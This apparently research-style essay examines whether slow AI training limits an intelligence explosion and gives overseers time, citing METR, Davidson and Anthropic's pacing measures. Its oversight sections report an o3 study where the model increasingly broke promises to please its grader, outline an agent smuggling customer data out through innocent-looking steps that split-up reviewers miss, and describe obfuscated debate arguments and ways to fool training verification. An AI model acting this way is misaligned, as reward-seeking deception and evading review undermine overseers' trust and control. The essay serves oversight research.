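| 3 | 6 months | 2 |
| 10 | 3.9 months | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.1 months | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 3 months | 4 |

Training makes up a quarter of the cycle, so by Amdahl's law the cycle can be at most four times as fast. Davidson's figures for 2025 were three months for a training run and one to two years between frontier models, which gives a limit of four to eight times.

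If each new model were about as large an improvement as today's, a fourfold limit would rule out the fastest forecasts. An explosion could still compress three years of progress into one year, but not ten years into one or three years into four months. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives a median of eight months between a superhuman coder and a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this gap equals about six years of progress at recent rates. Only two three-month training runs fit into eight months, so each would have to deliver about three years of progress.

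Such large steps are possible because a fixed training time limits only how often new models arrive, not how much better each one is. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. During a three-month run, each system could do seven and a half years of thinking about the next model. The systems would make less than seven and a half years of progress, because they would have to share chips for experiments and some ideas might need a full-size run to test. But they might still make far more progress than a human team does between models today.

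The delay also depends on the minimum training time, and the possibilities in earlier sections differ enormously. This table shows how many generations could follow one another in a year if research took no time.

| How training works | Minimum training time | Most generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 updates, 8-hour attempts, 256 updates during each attempt | 31 hours | 280 |
| 1,000 synchronous updates of about six minutes | 4 days | 86 |
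| 1,000 updates, 8-hour attempts, 8 updates during each attempt | 42 days | 9 |
| 1,000 updates, 30-day attempts, 256 updates during each attempt | 117 days | 3 |
| 1,000 synchronous updates, 8-hour attempts | 333 days | 1 |
| 100 synchronous updates, 30-day attempts | 8 years | 0.1 |

With the first two methods, other delays would limit progress long before training time did. The last two would make an intelligence explosion within a year almost impossible if each generation had to go through the full process, but companies have several ways to avoid repeating it.

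### Improving AI between training runs

The simplest approach is to keep doing research while a model trains. In the example with nine months of research and three of training, full overlap brings a new model every nine months instead of every 12. If research then speeds up without limit, the interval falls to three months, the same as it would without overlap.

A company could also start a run every month, so that three are always under way. If most of a run is spent waiting for attempts to finish, each run would still take three months with a third of the chips. New models would then arrive monthly, but the loop from AI research to better AI researchers would be no shorter. If a newly finished model discovered a better training method, the first model trained with it would still be three months away.

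Companies can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning after pretraining, letting models compute for longer before answering, and training them to write out their reasoning. An index based on one coding test showed no acceleration, possibly because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Reinforcement learning on an existing model avoids another pretraining run, but long attempts delay it more than any other phase of training.

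Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model need little or no training. If engineers halve the cost of running an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many copies the same day. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would make progress 23% faster. The extra researchers could also look for the next saving.

Whether this loop could sustain an explosion depends on r. Counting only improvements in running costs, Davidson and Houlden put r at between 1 and 2. They start from an estimate of about 1.4 for image-recognition software. They lower it because algorithms that make training more efficient reduce running costs by less, then raise it to include methods such as storing numbers less precisely and sending easy questions to smaller models. If they are right, progress could accelerate for a while without any model more capable than the first. Some of these savings involve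 training a smaller model, but that model can learn by imitating the larger one's existing answers, so it doesn't have to wait for new long attempts.

These gains would help least with skills the model lacks. A thousand extra copies of an agent that abandons six-month projects in the second month won't necessarily finish one. They might find a way to train a better agent, but the company may then have to wait for that agent to be trained.

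### When one attempt takes longer than a doubling

People discussing METR's time horizons online have raised a related problem. The doubling time was originally seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent figure at about three and a half. Suppose it fell to two months while models were learning tasks that take a person eight months. A single attempt might take longer than two months, so the horizon would have to double before any agent had finished one practice task of the new length.

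The argument mixes human working time with elapsed time. Eight months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,390 working hours. An agent working nonstop at human speed would finish in 58 days. The agent in the software-bug example did eight hours' work in 68 minutes. At that rate, the eight months of work would take about eight days.

But working faster only postpones the problem. If the agent's speed stays the same, an attempt takes twice as long each time the horizon doubles. After three more doublings, the tasks would take a person more than five years, and an attempt at the faster rate would take about 66 days. If the horizon doubled every two months, attempts would become that long in half a year. This would happen sooner for tasks that depend on a laboratory or a customer.

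A common reply is that people do long tasks as a series of short ones, and choosing the next short task is itself a short task. An agent that was good at both choosing and doing short tasks would not need practice on the full project. Critics respond, correctly, that an agent could do every part without knowing what the parts are. But managers usually divide up a project in far less time than it takes to carry out, so agents could also get practice at this quickly. That practice is hard to score when a plan's faults appear late, as in the battery example.

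Another reply is that an agent could learn while it works, as an employee does, and so get better at a long project without a separate training run. The horizon might then stop being a useful limit, but continual learning would not make the project itself any faster. If a problem takes ten years because each discovery depends on the last, hiring more researchers may not solve it in two.

The person who raised the problem thought it was unclear which effect would be larger, since each doubling of project length may also be easier to learn than the one before. Someone who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills needed for a two-year one. If agents are similar, they may never need to train on the longest projects.

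### Learning from less practice

Davidson makes a broader case, focused on scarce data, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Davidson expects AI researchers to find learning algorithms that need no more examples than people do, and people are proof that such learning is possible. These algorithms would affect elapsed training time as well as the amount of data needed.

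AI could develop the new algorithm on digital tasks with quick feedback and use it later on slower ones. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero learning algorithm can master either game. Similarly, developers first used the transformer for text, then found that it also worked for images and sound. If learning algorithms generally carry over this well, the search for a better one doesn't need hundreds of rounds of month-long attempts.

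Davidson sees several ways AI could come to learn from much less data. The most obvious is to make training from scratch more efficient, but Davidson is unsure how much less data language models need for this than they used to. Models already learn much more efficiently from material in their context, without any change to their weights, and Davidson expects this ability to improve greatly. It matters most for serial depth, because an agent could then use a lesson from the first week of a project in the second, with no weight update in between. Other possibilities are artificial training data and an entirely new approach to machine learning. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI will probably need new paradigms to learn so efficiently, and Davidson is among the optimists who expect this to happen quickly.

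Learning from fewer examples can take more rounds, as with the combination lock. But a pause for slow feedback doesn't have to be long. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their work for four months, which would give AI more than 300 years of experience in a single round. The recordings would show an agent how people do the job, but they wouldn't show what happens when the agent makes its own mistakes.

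A bigger difficulty is that AI would have to be very good at research before it found the new algorithm, so it would first have to learn research with the old methods. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that an accelerating explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. Researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and in a fast-changing field they have to keep rebuilding that judgement from a few examples. If the reader is right, a minimum training time could delay the start of an explosion considerably but have little effect once it was under way.

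Davidson expects some slowdown from data. New techniques won't have millions of human-written explanations for AI to learn from, and training data becomes harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. That estimate leaves out the time that long attempts take.

### The longest run worth making

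Long before any of this, companies have an economic reason to keep training runs short. A run that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms, so it can overtake one that started earlier. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple formula. Suppose a company has to finish by a fixed date and the technology available at the start improves at a continuous rate g per year. If the run lasts L years, the total useful computation is proportional to

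L × e^(−gL).

A longer run increases the first factor but lowers the second, because it has to start with older technology. The product is greatest when L = 1/g.

If hardware improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is about three and a half years. Adding an estimated 0.541 a year for algorithms cuts this to about 15 months. Epoch AI's 2025 update used annual improvements of 1.35 times for hardware and three times for algorithms, which gave 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and were on course to reach this limit around May 2027.

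Epoch AI's estimate is a maximum on how long companies would want to train, whereas serial depth sets a minimum on how long they have to. Faster progress lowers the maximum but doesn't necessarily lower the minimum. If algorithms improved twice as fast as Epoch AI assumed, the maximum would fall to 4.8 months, and at ten times the speed it would be about one month. If the minimum were three months, the maximum would equal it once algorithms were improving about 3.4 times as fast as assumed.

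That gives premise 4 a clearer test. A minimum training time is long if it exceeds the length a company would otherwise choose. By Epoch AI's central estimate, a 333-day minimum already exceeded that length in 2025, while a four-day minimum would not matter even if algorithms improved ten times as fast. A company facing the longer minimum would have strong reasons to use shorter tasks, train on older attempts or improve existing models, even if the results were somewhat worse.

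The formula assumes that a training run keeps the technology it starts with. A company that could switch to better algorithms partway through would lose less by starting early. Companies that rent chips have an incentive to wait, since they can then train very briefly on a huge number of them. As Sevilla and colleagues note, this works because training is largely parallel. If training required a long chain of slow attempts, a company could not make up for a late start by renting more chips.

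### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how fast progress is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

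Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

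A doubling is well within the fourfold limit from the earlier example, so it can't show whether such a limit exists. In that example, research must become three times as fast to double the speed of the whole cycle. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report. With training time fixed at a quarter of the original cycle, research ten times as fast would make the cycle 3.1 times as fast.

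Cotra explains the gap between ten and two without any minimum training time, so the gap should not be taken as a sign of slow training. Progress also depends on training compute, whose growth has not sped up, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithms two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten.

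Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says this finding covers the next year. The finding is some evidence that training time was not about to become a serious limit. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are usually quick to score. Slow feedback could hold back AI's progress on month-long projects without lowering the benchmark scores.

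Cotra's figures also suggest that if algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as Epoch AI assumed in 2025, the best length for a training run has already fallen from 8.6 months to between 3.3 and 4.8 months. That is still longer than the three-month runs Davidson described, but shorter than a six-month minimum would allow.

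## Whether longer training gives overseers more time

Premise 5 is that the people who oversee AI can use the extra time that slow training would give them. They could use some of it to study a model while it is still learning and to prepare for the next one. But slower training doesn't add time between finishing a model and deploying it, when outside evaluators sometimes get only a few days. A company can also start using a model before its training ends.

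The idea that longer training gives overseers more time came up in 2023, in the debate over Epoch AI's estimate of the longest training run worth making. Researchers who tested the estimate against past runs cared about run length partly because some safety methods take time. Developers can examine a model's internal workings partway through training, or set up honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. A longer run leaves more clock time for both. The researchers noted that a developer can pause even a short run to do this work, and they thought short runs were a bigger problem for government inspectors. But a company that pauses loses time to its rivals, so an unavoidable delay might give overseers time that no company would choose to give them.

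### Three kinds of oversight time

| Period | What overseers can do | Effect of a longer minimum training time |
|---|---|---|
| During a run | Test intermediate versions, and change or stop the run | Longer |
| Between finishing a model and using it | Test the finished model before it can do harm | None |
| Between one generation and the next | Study current models, improve tests, pass laws | Longer |

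Suppose a company spends nine months on research, three months on training and one week on outside testing. If training takes 11 months instead, new models arrive every 20 months rather than every 12. Overseers have eight more months to inspect the run, but the outside testers still get one week.

A week is a realistic length for pre-deployment testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked, includes only cases where the length of access is public. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 and three weeks to evaluate GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks.

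Outside evaluators could start earlier if companies gave them access during training. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. On a longer run, such evaluators would have more to do than a tester who arrives in the last week.

### What inspection during a run can find

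*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The researchers wanted to know whether training had taught the model reward-seeking, which means trying to please its grader (the automated process that scores its attempts) rather than doing what its developers intended.

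Ordinary tests can't detect it reliably, because a model behaves the same whether it follows the grader or the developers, as long as the two agree. The researchers therefore made the grader and the developers disagree. They trained two copies of the same version on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

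| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar for harmless coding style preferences, such as using double quotes. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its responses to other authorities changed much less.

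Much of this was artificial. The beliefs were false, the authorities were fictional versions of real ones, and the promise was part of a test. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that people used. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The gap is therefore more informative than either percentage. The method passed a check on a model with a known fault. Redwood Research had trained a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and its average gap on a coding preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

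A developer who had found the trend partway through the run could have changed the rewards or gone back to an earlier version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training and not only after release. Early versions may also be easier to understand. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, a model's reasoning about tests and oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

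But overseers who find the problem still have to fix it, and Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model what the grader now rewards. Their results also appeared 15 months after OpenAI released o3, so the researchers didn't have to keep up with a training run in progress.

Whether an audit could finish before the model changes much depends on why the run is slow. If an audit takes a week and each update takes six minutes, the model receives 1,680 updates before the audit ends. If each update waits for an eight-hour attempt, the model receives only 21, and the audited version is still nearly current. A run that is longer only because it has more updates gives overseers no extra time per update, and the o3 results suggest that more updates might increase reward-seeking.

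Training in a few large rounds would suit overseers even better. In Tian and colleagues' method, the weights stay fixed during each round of attempts, so if attempts took a month, overseers would have a month to study each version of the model. But the 1,024 updates that follow might take only a day, and the model could change a great deal in that time.

### How overseers lose the time

A company can use a model before its training run ends. If the version from day 200 of a 333-day run is already better at AI research than the previous model, the company can put it to work for the remaining 133 days. Slow training then delays the finished model, but the company can use much of its ability earlier.

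*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one remedy. The developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of each model version's exact weights, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would initially be ten days and might later rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

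Competition reduces the time between generations. If four companies each need a year to train a model and start three months apart, a new frontier model still arrives every three months. A regulator can inspect each run for a year, but has to follow four at once and has only three months to respond to each new model before the next one arrives.

Competition also affects how companies use their time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. A company that pauses for three months might lose its lead. A technical minimum on training time is better than a voluntary pause in this respect because rivals can't overtake by buying more chips, though they could by finding a method with a shorter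 minimum, such as training on shorter tasks.

Testing an agent on a long task takes as long as the task itself. To find out whether an agent hides a failure in the fifth month of a project, overseers may have to run it for five months. In synchronous training, each update waits for a full-length attempt, so a run of 100 updates leaves time for about 100 full-length tests in a row, however long the task is. If 256 updates can happen during one attempt, the same run might leave time for only one test.

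Testing the finished model is harder, because a five-month test can't begin until training ends. Reviewers working in parallel could read the record of a long attempt faster, but they couldn't speed up the attempt. The 20 business days in the European code are barely enough for one month-long attempt. Even preparing a test can take too long. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments to take significant time to develop.

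### Safety research that has to happen in order

Overseers also need to know how to respond to the problems they find, and some of the research needed to work that out may be sequential. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, aligning an AI with human-level general abilities takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding researchers can't shorten any of them.

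If such an AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. In this example, research that brings it two years closer would be a disaster, even if it also completed the other 900 person-years of work.

Soares thinks that studying the behaviour of existing models is the easiest work to do in parallel, because many people can make observations at once. Soares argues that theory is the hardest to do in parallel, because in mathematics and physics one generation often builds on slightly wrong concepts, and only the next learns enough from that work to replace them.

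Several commenters disputed how much safety research resembles theoretical physics. One pointed out that much more engineering work can be done in parallel, as its rapid progress in wartime shows. Another answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what solving it would involve. A third suggested that if AI improves slowly enough, people could use each generation of aligned AI to help align the next. Commenters also disagreed about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Many people can examine different parts of a model at once, but they may first need to discover how to interpret that kind of model.

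With Soares's numbers, a 333-day minimum training time would help human theorists very little, because 25 years of sequential work would span about 27 generations of models. Automated researchers could change this. Davidson and Houlden's think 30 times as fast as people, so they would do 25 years of thinking in ten months, within a single 333-day run. People would still have to check the results, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up slow experiments. The company would also have to assign the AI to safety instead of to making better models.

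A longer minimum training time would slow some safety research too. If the only way to test a fix for reward-seeking is to train a full-sized model, each test takes a full run. At 333 days per run, testing three fixes one after another would take about two and three-quarter years. Researchers would have more time to study existing models, but no extra chances to learn from new ones. They can test fixes on small models and short tasks first, though these tests might miss a problem that appears only on long tasks.

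Extra time may also matter less than extra safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new ability arrives, but it also exposes society to the risks at each level for longer. Moving it from customers doesn't change when abilities arrive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early reduces it to 51%, within one percentage point of the result from the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. These results depend on assumed numbers and on a limit on how long any capability can be delayed, so they don't rule out large benefits from a much longer delay.

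### Delays that companies choose

Anthropic announced two deliberate delays in November 2026. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei proposes a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

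The 14-day wait adds time between finishing a model and using it, which slow training doesn't do. Anthropic could still use the new model for safety research during those two weeks. As announced, however, the wait begins when training ends, and the announcement doesn't mention versions saved earlier in the run.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long such measures would delay advanced AI. Its response to Amodei is Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately calculated a delay using the group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

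| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
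| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15% limit on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates all come from the same group or its model, so they aren't independent. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low.

Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run sets it back only a few days because its research continues in the meantime. Staff can keep improving algorithms, tools and reinforcement learning with the models they already have, but they lose six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose that model would have made research 6% faster (an illustrative figure, not one from Lifland). Without it, work that would have taken 39.6 days takes 42, a loss of about 2.4 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed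 of research, the loss would be 21 days.

The run that starts in January can also use whatever the researchers have learned since November. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a related weakness in a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on how well pretrained models predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that such limits miss advances made outside pretraining. The small estimate would be wrong if a dangerous ability depended entirely on the postponed run, because that ability would then arrive about six weeks late.

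A wait after every new model has a larger effect because it repeats. Each model starts to help with research two weeks late, which delays the next one further. But as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that six generations would give 84 extra days if all progress stopped during each wait, and considers this hopelessly inadequate.

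A minimum training time resembles this repeated wait, since it delays every generation while research continues with older models. Unlike the voluntary wait, it would also delay rivals that use the same methods, and nobody would have to trust a company's promise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later training stages anyway.

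Overseers gain more from longer training than a delay in dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the delay as Amodei describes, its security staff get the full six weeks to prepare before the new model's weights exist, even if research loses only a few days. Slower kinds of safety work need far more time. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait after every new model would provide only about a third of a year.

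## Checking long agent runs in parallel

An agent that works for a month can leave a record of everything it wrote, every command it ran and every response it received. The agent had to produce its steps in order, but overseers can check the record in less than a month because many readers can work on different parts at the same time. This works if each reader can judge a step from the few other steps it depends on, and if the record shows how the agent reached its decisions.

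### Why checking can be faster than doing

Suppose a million logic gates form a row, and each needs the result of the one before. Computing the last gate's value one gate at a time takes a million steps. But if someone provides a list of every gate's value, a million checkers can each compare one gate with its inputs at the same time, and combining their results takes about 20 more steps. If the last value is wrong, at least one checker will find a mismatch, because the first wrong value can't follow from the correct values before it. So although evaluating circuits is P-complete, checking a complete list of values is very fast in parallel.

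People read much more slowly than agents write. A record of a million tokens is about 750,000 words. One person reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read it, while an agent writing 100 tokens per second produces it in under three. If 100 people split the record, each reads 7,500 words and finishes in half an hour. The total is still 50 hours of work, or slightly more if each reader also looks at the page before their own part.

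Reading time also lengthens training if people's scores decide the rewards. 1,000 synchronous updates with 8-hour attempts take at least 333 days. If each update also had to wait 50 hours for one person to read each record, the minimum would rise to 6.6 years. Splitting each record among 100 readers would reduce it to 354 days. But a batch of 128 such records would take 6,400 person-hours to read, so people could realistically read only a sample, and AI would have to read the rest.

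### Where reading in parts fails

A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look innocent. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and the record of its work is split into 100 parts. In part 12, it creates a test account. In part 47, it gives test accounts wider access so that a program will run. In part 88, it uses a test account to set up a nightly backup to an outside address. A different reader approves each step, but together the steps send customer data out of the company every night.

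To catch this, readers could list every lasting change in their part. Ten coordinators could each compare ten lists, and one person could compare the coordinators' notes. This adds only two short rounds of reading, but it fails if a reader thinks a change is too ordinary to list. Alternatively, a different reader could check each possible set of three parts. There are 161,700 sets, so with enough readers the check would finish in the hour and a half it takes to read one set, but it would take about 243,000 hours of work instead of 50.

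A step may also depend on something far away in the record. For example, deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it three days earlier. If the agent has to cite the instruction behind each action, a reader can look it up without reading everything in between. Some statements depend on the whole record, such as a claim that no experiment contradicted the agent's theory. Readers can still split up the record and each look for a contradicting experiment in their own part.

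Checking a run in parallel is harder when the meaning of a step depends on the state of the entire project. Saving a copy of the project at the start of each part can help. One reader judges whether the changes that follow make sense given that copy, while the reader of the previous part confirms that the earlier work led to it.

Parallel reading can't cover text that the agent hasn't written yet, so overseers who want to prevent an action have to make the agent wait before taking it. If an agent takes 400 actions and a person spends a minute approving each, the attempt takes almost seven hours longer. Pausing only before actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, adds much less time. Overseers can also read along as the agent works. At 100 tokens per second, an agent writes about 4,500 words a minute, so 18 people who each read 250 words a minute can keep up by taking turns with the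 pages. When the agent asks to make a payment, they have only about the last minute of text left to read.

### Debate

Debate reduces the amount people have to read, rather than dividing it among more readers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

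One proposal for checking long calculations is repeated halving. Suppose one debater, Alice, states the result of a million-step calculation and also the result after 500,000 steps. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then gives the result in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

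Irving and colleagues tested a much simpler debate about handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels that the programs picked. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, 74.4% after a debate, and 88.9% after a debate in which the dishonest program had to commit to one false answer in advance. The programs could not lie about the pixels, which made judging much easier than it would be with an agent's account of its own work.

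The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a version in which the honest side needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited power. One debater writes out every step, the other names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that for a task of T steps, the debaters' work grows as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

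Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. With a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits for the number of the gate that Bob names, one for its value and two for its inputs. In an agent's record, each of these would be a passage rather than a bit, but the judge might still need only minutes instead of 50 hours.

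Bob has to find the bad step first, but many copies of Bob can search the record in parallel. Bob could expose the plan to steal customer data by naming the account, the wider access and the backup, so that the judge reads only those three passages. Debates about finished records can run at once. If the debaters are choosing an agent's next action, Irving and colleagues note that each action needs its own debate, because nobody can work out the next action until the agent has taken the previous one.

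The 2023 work also covers judgements that vary by chance, since people don't always agree. In its example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see a clear flaw. The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final conclusion.

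That number doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can still be very large. With K at 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The figure comes from a proof that has to cover every case, and practical debates would probably need far fewer.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can't always find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument that had to contain a mistake, but the honest side couldn't say where. They call this an obfuscated argument. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number that is extremely hard to factor, although a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who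 could always tell which would be able to factor the number.

The judge can't simply reject such arguments, because honest ones may look the same. Both are long and seem to have a small chance of a mistake at every step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They add that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their arguments in full and an AI can check them.

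This helps with checking what an agent did, since its actions are already in the record. Obfuscation is a bigger problem when the agent has to justify a conclusion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation can be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps that a person could judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Bob's task easier. Alice divides an argument into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice scores by picking an estimate and correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a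 mistake the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point, so she gains very little.

The disadvantage is that some honest arguments lose too. Alice needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probability of each claim. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A proof that fails if any one of a thousand steps is wrong is much more fragile. Bob's work also grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so Alice can use only a few at a time. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of this stability.)

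Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to debate because the two debaters may not be equally capable and both may be dishonest. They instead use a single AI that has to prove its work to the judge. If the conclusion would survive wrong answers to a given fraction of the human judgements, the judge needs to check a number roughly proportional to the inverse of that fraction (100 for 1%), however many judgements there were. But if the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all.

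Looking for one harmful action in a month of work is a fragile task of this kind. If the work is split into 100 parts and one contains the action, reading ten parts at random finds it one time in ten.

### Rerunning a training run in pieces

Inspectors can check a training run in parallel if the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. An inspector can start from any checkpoint without waiting for the earlier updates. If a run takes 100 days and its checkpoints divide it into 100 equal pieces, an inspector with 100 times as much hardware can repeat the whole run in a day.

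That would take as much computation as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government checking every run this way would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The paper uses tests that need less computation to decide which pieces to rerun. Chips introduce small differences each time, so the gap between the rerun's final weights and the saved weights only has to be small relative to how far the weights moved. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes rerunning selected pieces as part of a wider inspection system, but warns that researchers had already found ways to fool the original method for choosing them.

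Choi and colleagues' main test uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If a company did train on certain texts between two checkpoints, as it claims, the second checkpoint should predict those texts better than the first. Testing 1% of the texts adds about 1.3% to the run's compute. In experiments with a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the test detected invented checkpoints and a record made by joining two separate runs.

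The test can't find texts the company secretly added, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. When the researchers put extra texts into a single piece, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and rerunning the piece confirmed the problem. But a modest amount of extra text in a few pieces could escape notice.
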